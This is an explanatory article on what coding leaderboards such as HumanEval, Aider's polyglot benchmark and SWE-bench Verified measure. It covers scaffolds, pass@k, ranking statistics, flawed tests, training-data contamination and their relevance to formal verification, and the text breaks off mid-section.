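# What coding leaderboards such as Aider and SWE-bench measure, and whether they can guide the choice of a model for formal verification

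## How a coding leaderboard turns tasks into a ranking

A coding leaderboard ranks AI language models by how well they do on programming tasks. Software companies consult these tables when they choose a model, and AI developers cite them when they release one. Each table is based on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Some benchmarks consist of short exercises. Aider's polyglot leaderboard, run by the makers of that open-source coding assistant, has 225 of them in six programming languages. Others, such as SWE-bench Verified, use real bug reports from open-source projects and grade each repair with tests the model does not see. In formal verification, a program comes with a machine-checked proof that it does what it should. A team choosing a model for this work may consult the same tables, but whether the tables help depends on what their scores measure.

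HumanEval is the simplest benchmark to explain. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), a paper from OpenAI, introduced it as a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. One problem asks for a function called `incr_list`, which adds one to every number in a list and returns the result. The model receives the first line of the function, a one-sentence description and two examples, one of which turns `[1, 2, 3]` into `[2, 3, 4]`. It has to continue the text, and a single line is enough: `return [i + 1 for i in l]`.

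The scaffold is the program that runs a model on a task. For HumanEval, it only sends the prompt and cuts the output off where the model starts another function or class. The grader is the software that then applies the answer, runs the tests and records pass or fail. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, each of which calls the function and compares the result with the expected one. The model solves a problem only if every test passes. The score is the pass rate, the share of problems solved.

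Earlier researchers often graded code by its resemblance to a reference solution. Chen and colleagues rightly object that many different programs do the same thing. When they scored their model's answers against reference solutions using BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

The scaffold matters much more on larger tasks. It gives the model tools to search files, edit them and run commands, and it decides when to stop. A leaderboard score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold and its reasoning-effort setting, which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers. *SWE-Nexus* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models under three scaffolds on 600 tasks, each of which asks for the missing functions of a real project. Under Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 37.8% of the tasks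 and GPT-5.4 solved 26.8%. Under Cline, another coding agent, Opus solved 26.5% and GPT-5.4 solved 31.2%, so the two models swapped places. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found a gap of similar size between scaffolds. GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3% with a bare command-line scaffold and 50.7% with OpenAI's own.

Not every change of scaffold does this. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports runs of Claude Opus 5 in four Claude Code settings, including one without the file-editing tools and one with a year-old release. The model passed between 34 and 37 of 45 tasks in each. But those settings are all variants of one scaffold, whereas Yu and colleagues compare different scaffolds, as does a leaderboard that lets each developer bring its own.

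### From 28.8% to the ceiling

HumanEval is now outdated because recent models solve more than 90% of its problems. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on public code, solved 28.8% on the first attempt, and the general-purpose GPT-3 solved none. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 68.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 95.7% for GPT-5, both with a plain prompt. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 90.7% and 95.2% for eight recent OpenAI and Anthropic models on HumanEval+, a stricter version with many more tests.

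If a model passes a share p of N tasks, and the tasks are a random draw from some larger pool, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/N). For p = 0.94 and N = 164, this is about 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 3.6 points either way. The best and worst of the eight models are only 4.5 points apart, and their confidence intervals overlap. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the leading systems score so high that it hardly separates them. Developers often respond by replacing the benchmark with a harder version, as Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*.

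A second problem is contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or solutions in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand because their training data included a large part of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, which already held solutions to many existing exercises. But HumanEval has been public since 2021, so contamination is hard to rule out for any current model, and Li and colleagues do not rule it out.

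### One attempt or several

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Codex wrote a correct `incr_list` with probability 0.9, but only 0.005 for a harder HumanEval problem, which asks for a function to undo a simple scrambling of text. So a benchmark needs a rule for how many attempts count.

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. The obvious way to estimate it is to make k attempts and see, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of samples per problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

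pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

If c = 3 of n = 10 samples are correct, the formula for k = 1 gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the plain success rate. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five samples, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92. The simpler estimate 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, which treats 0.3 as the true success rate, is biased and comes out too low on average.

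The same model thus scores 30% or 92% on the same problem, depending on how many attempts it gets. Codex went from 28.8% to 70.2% on HumanEval when it had 100 attempts instead of one. The higher number matters to a user only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when an oracle that knows the tests picks the best sample. A programmer who wants one suggestion from an autocomplete tool has no such oracle.

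For someone who needs the model to work every time, the relevant measure is the probability that all k attempts succeed. In the example above, this is zero for k = 5 because there were only three successes. This measure and pass@k can rank models differently even on easy problems. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol had a slightly lower pass@1 than GPT-5.4 on HumanEval+ (93.3% against 93.9%) but solved more problems in all five attempts (92.7% against 88.4%).

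Repeated sampling takes little compute when the task is to write a function of a few lines. Each attempt at a task that spans a whole repository is long and takes a lot of compute, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) argues that the evaluation method that suits HumanEval does not work for such tasks.

### Three ways to rank

Most coding benchmarks rank models by pass rate, which is the most direct method. The grading is all-or-nothing. Yu and colleagues recorded one attempt in which a model's patch passed 128 of 141 hidden checks but counted as a failure, the same as a patch that passes none. When they gave partial credit, weighted by how much code each check covers, the leader under Claude Code changed from Claude Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.5.

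Other leaderboards average several benchmarks. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Coding is one of the four and makes up 25% of the total. Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points in coding and trails it by 4 points in each of the other three categories. A's index then differs from B's by 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 4 = −0.5 points, so A ranks lower despite its better coding score. The evaluations also change between versions, so an unchanged model can move in the ranking. The June 2026 version gave 8% of the weight to SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark that version 5.0.1 no longer includes (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

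The third method asks people. On the site Arena, a user describes a website, two anonymous models each build it, and the user votes for the better one, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains. No one writes tests or a reference solution. To turn the votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. Each model i gets a score xᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j depends only on the difference between the two scores. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) gives it as

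P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(xᵢ − xⱼ)).

The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards then rescale these scores, following the chess convention, so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On this scale, a model with a lead of d points has a 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) probability of winning a comparison. For d = 100, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25) ≈ 0.56, and 1/1.56 ≈ 0.64, so a model that leads by 100 points should win about 64% of its comparisons.

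On 19 June 2026, the web-development board of Arena (2026), with 391,241 votes on 90 models, ranked Claude Fable 5 first at 1654 and GLM-5.2 second at 1593. By the same formula, the leader would win about 59% of direct comparisons, a smaller advantage than the four-digit scores may suggest. The order of neighbouring models may mean even less. In the January edition of the same board, LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026), the second-place model scored 1481, plus or minus 17 points, and its true rank could be anywhere from second to fifth.

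The method also assumes that the pairings are an unbiased sample and that a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that the published data doesn't identify voters, so one person may account for many votes. A vote records which website someone preferred. A user who tries a page for a minute is unlikely to notice that it mishandles a rare input, which is the sort of fault that formal verification is meant to rule out.

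### Does the score measure the ability?

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where traits such as intelligence can't be measured directly, as height can. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to assess the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Judging the validity of a coding benchmark requires answering three questions.

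HumanEval's problems are standalone functions, some of them comparable to simple interview questions. None involves changing a large program that other people wrote, which takes up much of a professional programmer's time. Other benchmarks have similar gaps. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

A program can pass seven or eight tests and still be wrong on inputs nobody tried. HumanEval+ adds more tests for this reason, about 764 per problem according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). A test can also reject a correct program by requiring a detail that the task never mentioned.

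If two benchmarks both measure a general ability, their scores should rise and fall together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) discusses this property as convergent validity. Li and colleagues ran eight models on both HumanEval+ and their own benchmark of business workflows, such as refunds and insurance claims. The rank correlation was 0.50, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. OpenAI's o3-pro trailed GPT-5.4 by 3 points on the coding problems but by 46 on the workflows, so anyone who picked o3-pro for office work because of the small gap in coding would have chosen badly. The correlation is only a rough figure, because eight models are few and the coding scores were close to the maximum, which left little order to compare.

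### Tests and proofs

Formal verification answers the second question differently. It starts from a specification, a precise statement in logic of what a program must do. For `incr_list`, with input l and result r, the specification requires that r has the same length as l and that r[i] = l[i] + 1 for every position i.

A test suite can check this only for the lists it contains. A faulty version might work for lists of up to 1,000 numbers and return an empty list for anything longer. Tests that use only shorter lists would never expose the fault. A proof has to cover all lists. If the function uses a loop, the usual proof rests on an invariant, a statement that stays true as the loop runs. Here the invariant is that after k steps, the result holds k numbers, and each is one more than its counterpart in l. It holds before the first step, when the result is empty. Each step preserves it by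 appending the next number plus one. When the loop ends, k equals the length of l, so the invariant implies the specification.

A proof checker, such as Dafny, Verus or Lean, accepts a program or theorem only if every step of its proof is complete. The faulty version fails because no valid proof shows that its code meets the specification. The checker can also expose cases that the programmer forgot. In Rust, a common type of whole number has a maximum of 2,147,483,647, and Verus will reject the "+ 1" until the specification excludes that value from the input or the program handles it.

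A proof checker cannot establish that the specification matches what its author meant. If the author had written only the first part, about length, a function that returns the list unchanged would satisfy it, and the checker would accept the proof. So the question about grades also applies to benchmarks of formally verified code, where it concerns the specification rather than the tests.

The checker also makes pass@k more useful, because it can serve as the oracle that Chen and colleagues had to imagine, which picks the correct sample out of many. If the specification is right, a team can let a model try a hundred times and keep an attempt that the checker accepts. For such a team, a model with a modest pass@1 and a high pass@100 may be the better choice, but a leaderboard that reports only first attempts would not show this.

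## Aider's polyglot leaderboard: 225 exercises in six languages

Aider's leaderboard counts an exercise as solved if the model gets it right within two attempts. If the first attempt fails, the model receives the list of failed tests before the second. This is close to how people use Aider, an open-source command-line tool by Paul Gauthier. The user asks for a change to a project in plain language, a language model replies with an edit, and Aider applies it to the files.

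Gauthier built the first version of the benchmark in 2023 to decide how models should format their edits for Aider, rather than to rank models. Aider has to extract the edits from the model's reply, so it tells the model which format to use. OpenAI had just released an interface through which models return structured data, and Gauthier wanted to know whether Aider should switch to it. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* describes the test, which used 133 Python exercises from Exercism, a website where people learn to program. Every model did worse with the new interface than when it returned the whole file as text, so Gauthier did not switch.

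The same exercises could also compare models. In March 2024, Aider (2024) ran Anthropic's new Claude 3 Opus on them and reported that it beat all of OpenAI's models. But the exercises were mostly small, and usually needed only a few dozen lines of code, as Aider itself acknowledged. A sample record in the benchmark's README file, also by Aider, has Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 77.4% in July 2024. (The record gives the number of exercises as 225, but its date and percentages fit only the older set of 133.)

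### Exercises that most models failed

In December 2024, Gauthier introduced a harder set. According to LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Edit*, it includes only exercises that three or fewer of seven top coding models had solved. This left 225 exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The aim was for the best models to score between 5% and 50%, leaving room for later ones to improve.

At first, most scores fell in that range. *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* (2025) reports 18.2% for GPT-4o, and Willison reported 48.4% for a preview of DeepSeek-V3, then in second place. Only OpenAI's o1 scored above the range, at 62%.

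Because of the selection rule, a score on this set is not the share of ordinary exercises that a model can solve. On the runs Gauthier used for the selection, the seven models' average score cannot have been higher than 3/7, or 43%, however good they were. A drop from 77% on the old set to 50% on the new one would not mean that a model had become worse, because scores on the two sets are not comparable.

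The rule also biases comparisons between the seven models and later ones, in favour of the later ones. Suppose that seven equally good models each solve 60% of a large pool of exercises, and that their failures are independent. If we keep only the exercises that three or fewer of them solved, an average of 2.6 models solved each remaining exercise, so the seven average 37%. An equally good eighth model would still solve 60%. The real gap is surely smaller, because an exercise that is hard for one model tends to be hard for all of them. The seven would also score somewhat higher on a second run if some of their failures were bad luck. The bias matters less for comparisons among the models currently at the top of the table, which all came out after the selection.

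Another side effect is that the rule tends to keep exercises whose tests require something the instructions never mention, because most models fail them. Gauthier knew that the instructions in the Python set could be imprecise about what the tests required, and gave this as one reason for the second attempt.

### One exercise from start to finish

One of the Python exercises is `book-store`, listed in Harbor's *aider/aider-polyglot*, a repackaged version of the benchmark. A bookshop sells a series of five books at $8 each and gives a discount on sets of different titles: 5% for two, 10% for three, 20% for four and 25% for all five. The program must find the lowest price for a basket of books. The starting file contains one empty function, `total(basket)`.

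Aider sends the model this file, the instructions and a short standard addition, which Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* quotes. The model must not rename existing functions, since the tests may call them, and it may use only standard libraries. It does not see the tests.

The reply has to follow an edit format. In the format called diff, which most of the leading models use, the model copies the lines it wants to replace and then writes the new ones:

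```
book_store.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
def total(basket):
    pass
=======
def total(basket):
    return 800 * len(basket)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Aider finds the copied lines in the file and replaces them with the new ones. If the model copied the original lines incorrectly, the edit may fail even if the new code is correct.

The answer above charges full price for every book (in cents), so it would fail. A more plausible first attempt would repeatedly remove the largest possible set of different titles from the basket and price it, until the basket is empty. If the basket holds two copies of each of the first three books and one copy of each of the other two, this method makes a set of five and a set of three, which cost 5 × $8 × 0.75 + 3 × $8 × 0.90 = $51.60. But two sets of four cost only 2 × 4 × $8 × 0.80 = $51.20, so the method gives the wrong price.

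The grader runs the tests, and Aider sends the model the error output, which would show here that a test expected 5120 and got 5160. In the original Python benchmark, Aider cut this output off after 50 lines to fit the smaller models' memory. Aider also tells the model that the tests are correct and that it should fix the code. The tests are only partly hidden, because a failure can reveal some of the expected answers. In this example, the model could fix its method by turning each pair of a five-set and a three-set into two four-sets.

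The exercise ends after the second attempt. The record of a run gives one pass rate for the first attempt and another for both attempts combined, and the leaderboard ranks models by the combined rate. In the README's sample record, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 57.1% of the 133 exercises on the first attempt and 77.4% after both, so it repaired 27 of its 57 initial failures.

Aider shows a model the test errors from its first attempt before the second, whereas pass@2 gives it two independent attempts. Aider's method is closer to how people use a proof checker, which also reports what it could not accept so that the model can try again. But Aider allows only one correction, and someone verifying code has no reason to stop there.

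### Reading the table

Steel.dev's *Aider* has a copy of the official table dated 8 June 2026. Eight of the copy's first 15 rows are below. The number of solved exercises and the cost per solved exercise are calculated from the other columns.

| System | Solved, of 225 | Score | Correct edit format | Cost of the run | Cost per solved exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 198 | 88.0% | 91.6% | $29.08 | 15¢ |
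| GPT-5 (medium) | 195 | 86.7% | 88.4% | $17.69 | 9¢ |
| o3-pro (high) | 191 | 84.9% | 97.8% | $146.32 | 77¢ |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June preview (32k thinking) | 187 | 83.1% | 99.6% | $49.88 | 27¢ |
| o3 (high) | 183 | 81.3% | 94.7% | $21.23 | 12¢ |
| GPT-5 (low) | 183 | 81.3% | 86.7% | $10.37 | 6¢ |
| o3 (high) + GPT-4.1 | 176 | 78.2% | 100% | $17.55 | 10¢ |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (Reasoner) | 167 | 74.2% | 97.3% | $1.30 | 0.8¢ |

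The edit-format column gives the share of exercises in which the model kept to the format required by Aider. GPT-5 leads the table but kept to the format less often than any other model shown here. At high effort it broke the format in about 19 exercises and failed 27, so formatting can explain at most about 19 of its failures, and probably fewer, because a model can recover from a malformed edit.

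The edit format can greatly affect a model's score. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy*, from Aider, reports that a new format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 20% to 61% on a separate benchmark, where the model had often replaced code with placeholder comments. Aider therefore gives popular models the format that suits them best, according to its *Editing format* page, and lesser-known models the "whole" format, in which they return the complete file. A guide by 0bserver07 explains that Gemini models have their own variant of diff because they often get the ordinary one wrong. This is sensible if the aim is to show how well each model works in Aider, but it means the scaffold varies a little from row to row, and a new model may score below its ability until someone finds the right format for it.

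The cost column gives the price of running all 225 exercises and is perhaps the most useful part of the table. OpenAI's o3-pro cost five times as much as GPT-5 (high) and solved seven fewer exercises. GPT-5 (high) cost $11.39 more than GPT-5 (medium) and solved three more, or almost $4 for each additional exercise. DeepSeek's model solved 84% as many exercises as the leader for less than a twentieth of the money. A team that can check answers automatically might prefer to run the cheap model several times. The costs depend on prices at the time of the run, so a buyer would have to recalculate them.

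In the row "o3 (high) + GPT-4.1", o3 plans each change and GPT-4.1 writes the edit. The pair solved seven fewer exercises than o3 alone, but it was cheaper and never broke the format. An earlier pair, DeepSeek R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 64.0% for $13.29 in February 2025, just behind the new leader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 64.9% for $36.83. Epoch AI reports that the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52% on its own. The 64.0% is the pair's score, so a company with access to only one of the two models couldn't expect to match it.

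The same is true of rows with one model, because Aider is part of every system in the table. Refact.ai, which makes another coding agent, ran the 225 exercises with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reports a score of 93.3% in *Refact.ai Agent scores highest on Aider's Polyglot Benchmark*. That is 28 points more than the model scored in Aider's own run, and more than any model in the official table. Refact.ai's agent plans, tests and refines its work before it finishes, whereas Aider allows one correction. The two runs therefore differ in procedure as much as in tool, and the company had an interest in the result. Even so, the gap is larger than the 16 points between first and fifteenth place in Aider's table.

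### Three exercises apart

GPT-5 solved 198 exercises at high effort and 195 at medium effort, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. The standard error of a score of 88% on 225 exercises is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 225) ≈ 2.2 points, by the formula used above for HumanEval. The 95% margin is therefore about 4 points either way for one score, and about 6 points for the difference between two such scores if their errors are independent.

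So the table gives no good reason to think that high effort is better than medium effort, or that GPT-5 (high) is better than o3-pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 (high)'s lead of 6.7 points over o3 (high) is borderline, and its lead of 14 points over DeepSeek's model is well outside the margin. A paired test, which uses only the exercises that one system solved and the other failed, could better separate models with close scores, but it needs each model's result on every exercise.

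These margins describe how much a score might change with a different set of similar exercises. Scores also change when the same model is run on the same exercises again. Gauthier measured this on the Python set by running a version of GPT-3.5 ten times, and concluded that the variation was not large. He had noticed that identical requests could get different replies even at the setting meant to remove randomness, which changed the results of some exercises. Running every model many times would have averaged out these differences, but he decided against it because of the cost.

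### A table from 2025

The leader in June 2026 was a model OpenAI had released in August 2025. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, which appear in more recent studies of other benchmarks, are not in the first 15 rows. Steel.dev warns that new models may be missing until Aider runs them. Unless Aider has added many results since June, a team choosing a model in late 2026 will not find its main candidates there and should treat the table as a record of 2025.

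Speed was once one of the leaderboard's strengths. In February 2025, the programmer Simon Willison called it one of his favourite independent benchmarks in *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, partly because Gauthier was so quick to evaluate new models.

Later scores come from developers and from websites that collect results. AI Stats' *aider polyglot* lists 80% for Seed 2.0 Pro in February 2026, taken from the developer's own table. Claude Opus 4.5 is in first place with 89.4% in There's AI For That's *AI benchmarks*, but Steel.dev's copy of the official table does not include that score. Without the settings used to obtain it, nobody can tell whether it is comparable with GPT-5's 88.0%.

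Such sites also make mistakes about the benchmark. AI Stats describes GPT-5's score as "Pass @ 1", although the official ranking counts the second attempt. LLM Reference's *Code editing across 8 programming languages* gives the wrong number of languages in its title, since the benchmark covers six. It does confirm that GPT-5 (high) was still listed at 88% on 7 June 2026.

### Public exercises, small programs

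All 225 exercises come from Exercism's public collections, and Aider (2024) put the selected set on GitHub on 22 December 2024. Any model trained since then may have seen it. Gauthier acknowledged this problem from the start, writing that all of the code for the Python exercises was probably in the models' training data.

The selection rule offers some protection against contamination. The seven models had probably been trained on many of these exercises too, and most of them still failed, so exposure alone was not enough to solve them at the time. But later models may have been trained on the solutions more often or memorized them better. Scores rose from 18.2% for a GPT-4o version of November 2024 to 88.0% for GPT-5 nine months later, and the leaderboard can't show how much of the increase came from memorization. Finding out would require newer tasks. The evidence of contamination is much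 more direct for SWE-bench Verified, the next case.

The leaderboard still has advantages over a collection of developers' claims. It has one operator and one tool, and each run's record includes the settings and exact code version so that others can repeat it. These records are more important because Aider also accepts results from outsiders. Another strength is that it covers six languages. *Multi-LCB* (2026) tested 24 models on the same problems in several programming languages and found systematic differences between languages, as well as signs that contamination affects some languages more than others. A good score in Python is therefore weak evidence about Rust. Aider's single score for all six languages is broader evidence, but it can hide a weakness in the one language a team uses.

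The main gap for formal verification is that none of the exercises require a proof. For `book-store`, a proof would have to show that no way of dividing a basket into sets costs less than the price `total` returns, and a model may well write the correct program without being able to prove this. Only a comparison with benchmarks of verified code can show whether the models that rank high on Aider's leaderboard are also good at proofs.

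The exercises also leave out much of ordinary programming. The instructions describe what the program should do, and the error messages clear up some of what the instructions leave vague, so the model never has to work out what a customer meant. It can't spend an hour running commands and experimenting, because it gets only two replies. Aider's prompt names the files to change, so the model doesn't have to find the cause of a fault in a large project that other people wrote.

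## SWE-bench Verified: real bug reports graded by hidden tests

Unlike Aider's exercises, SWE-bench requires the model to find a fault in a large project. The model receives a bug report or feature request from a real project, along with all of the project's code, and must write a patch (a set of changes to the files). *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects, such as the web framework Django and the algebra library SymPy. On average, the code is 438,000 lines long, excluding tests, and the developers' own fix changes 33 lines.

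SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks, which OpenAI published in 2024 after software developers had reviewed them. It became a standard score in announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting it because many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and because models had seen some of the answers in training.

### From a merged fix to a task

On GitHub, users report a problem by opening an issue. A developer submits a fix as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They ran those tests on the code before and after the developer's fix. They discarded the task if no test went from failing to passing or if the project did not install and run properly,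 which left 2,294 tasks.

The two runs also divide the tests into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developer's fix, so they check whether a patch solves the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and check whether a patch has broken something that used to work. The model isn't shown any of these tests, and its patch must pass all of them to solve the task.

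One task concerns `kernS`, a SymPy function that turns text into an algebraic expression. A user reported that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` crashes because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The fail-to-pass test makes the same call and checks that the result equals 2x/(x−1). The model's patch need not resemble the reference patch, the developer's own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this as an example of a good task because the test checks exactly what the user asked for.

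The developers wrote the hidden tests to check their own fixes, not to judge other people's, and 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so the tests can reject a correct fix or accept a wrong one.

### How OpenAI chose the 500

In another task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn asks why a function ignores its `copy` setting. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning with specific wording, including the version in which the setting will be removed. They chose that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model can't see, so a model could solve the task only by guessing the text of the warning.

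To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the original benchmark. Three of them independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3, or flagged another serious problem. The reviewers found vague descriptions in 38.3% of the tasks and unfair tests in 61.1%. In total, 68.3% of the tasks failed the review.

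That left about 540 tasks. OpenAI took 500 of them, including as many of the most time-consuming ones as possible. Even so, the reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take a developer more than an hour, and that 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

With the best scaffold that OpenAI tried, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of Verified, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The pass rate also rose within individual difficulty levels, which suggests that the review had removed impossible tasks rather than shifted the selection toward easier ones.

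### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than half a year earlier. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the best model or a human.

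The most common flaw was a narrow test, which accepts only a particular way of writing the solution. OpenAI found narrow tests in 35.5% of the audited tasks. Its example, pylint-4551, comes from a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of a program's classes. A user complains that the diagrams leave out type hints, which are a programmer's notes on what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter declared as `a: str = None`, the diagram should show `a : String`.

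The developer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The function doesn't appear in the issue. A model's patch may read the type hints correctly and draw the right diagram, but if it has no function with this name, the import fails and the test file stops with an error before checking any diagrams.

Another 18.8% of the tasks had wide tests, which check for features that the task description leaves out. In sympy-18199, the function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, the result of `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17.

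A model can fix this by adding a check for that case. But the original pull request also resolved two other issues and made the function work when p is not a prime number. The tests cover all three issues, but the model is given the description of only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

Another 5.1% of the audited tasks had other flaws. OpenAI found about 49 tasks with narrow tests, 26 with wide tests and 7 with other problems. These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the 500 in Verified. The 59.4% figure does not describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up.

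OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. o3 passed them reliably, so few of them can have tests that reject most correct patches. Their tests may well be too lenient, but an audit based on a model's failures is badly suited to finding that problem.

Some tasks go unsolved because they are hard rather than broken. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at the 51 tasks that none of the ten highest-scoring entries on the public leaderboard had solved. The 2024 reviewers had estimated that a third of these would take over an hour, compared with 9% of all tasks in Verified.

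If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, a model without inside knowledge could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was less than three points below that.

### Wrong patches that pass

SymPy's `Point2D` rejects points with imaginary coordinates. A user reported that it also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was off. An agent called CodeStory wrote a patch that skips the check whenever evaluation is off. The patch makes (1, 2) work again and passes the tests, but it also allows imaginary coordinates in that mode. The reference patch corrects the check instead.

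Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found this patch when they re-examined the passing patches of three agents on Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, a flaw that would be easy to fix. The researchers first ran all of each project's tests, and on average 7.8% of the passing patches failed a test in another file.

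Wang and colleagues then had a language model write new tests to show where a passing patch behaves differently from the reference patch, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. Such a difference may be acceptable, because an issue can leave several choices open. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about six percentage points. The true figure could be much higher, depending on the undecided cases.

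In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used a language model to write extra tests, and reviewed by hand the cases where a patch and the reference patch gave different results. In one example, from the plotting library seaborn, a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values should ignore pairs with missing data. The original test covers only data with gaps in both x and y. One agent's patch removed the gaps from x and y separately and raised an error if the two lists no longer had the same length. It passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x had a gap.

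Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 26 tasks in Verified with tests this weak. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 of them were wrong. The software that reads the test results was also faulty. It searches the printed log for test names, and when an entry ran over two lines, it could mistake a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for a test name. Using a corrected version, the researchers found 79 more patches in Verified that the original had wrongly counted as passing, though a few of these overlap with the 92.

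A later study, *SWE-ABS* (2026), reports a higher error rate. It applied stronger tests to 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. In one task, the old test tried only text passwords, so 25 patches passed although they failed on other kinds of input. If a fifth of an agent's passing patches are wrong, a score of 79% falls to about 63%.

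These estimates differ partly because the studies looked at different agents and put different amounts of effort into finding bad patches. They also depend on what counts as wrong. A stronger test catches more bad patches, but it may also require behaviour that the issue never asked for, which makes it another wide test. The 51 undecided patches in Wang and colleagues' sample show how often the issue text doesn't settle which behaviour is correct. A formal verification team would have to settle this before writing any code, since the specification of `Point2D` must define which coordinates are allowed under which settings.

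Some tasks also include the solution in the issue text or comments. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026), Aleithan and colleagues screened successful patches by hand in 2024 and found this in 32.67% of cases. Such patches may be correct, but copying a fix that a user has proposed takes much less skill than working one out, and both count equally toward the pass rate.

### Remembered answers

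The issues, code and fixes have been on GitHub for years, so they are likely to be in any large model's training data. OpenAI first noticed signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a detail from Django's release notes, that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

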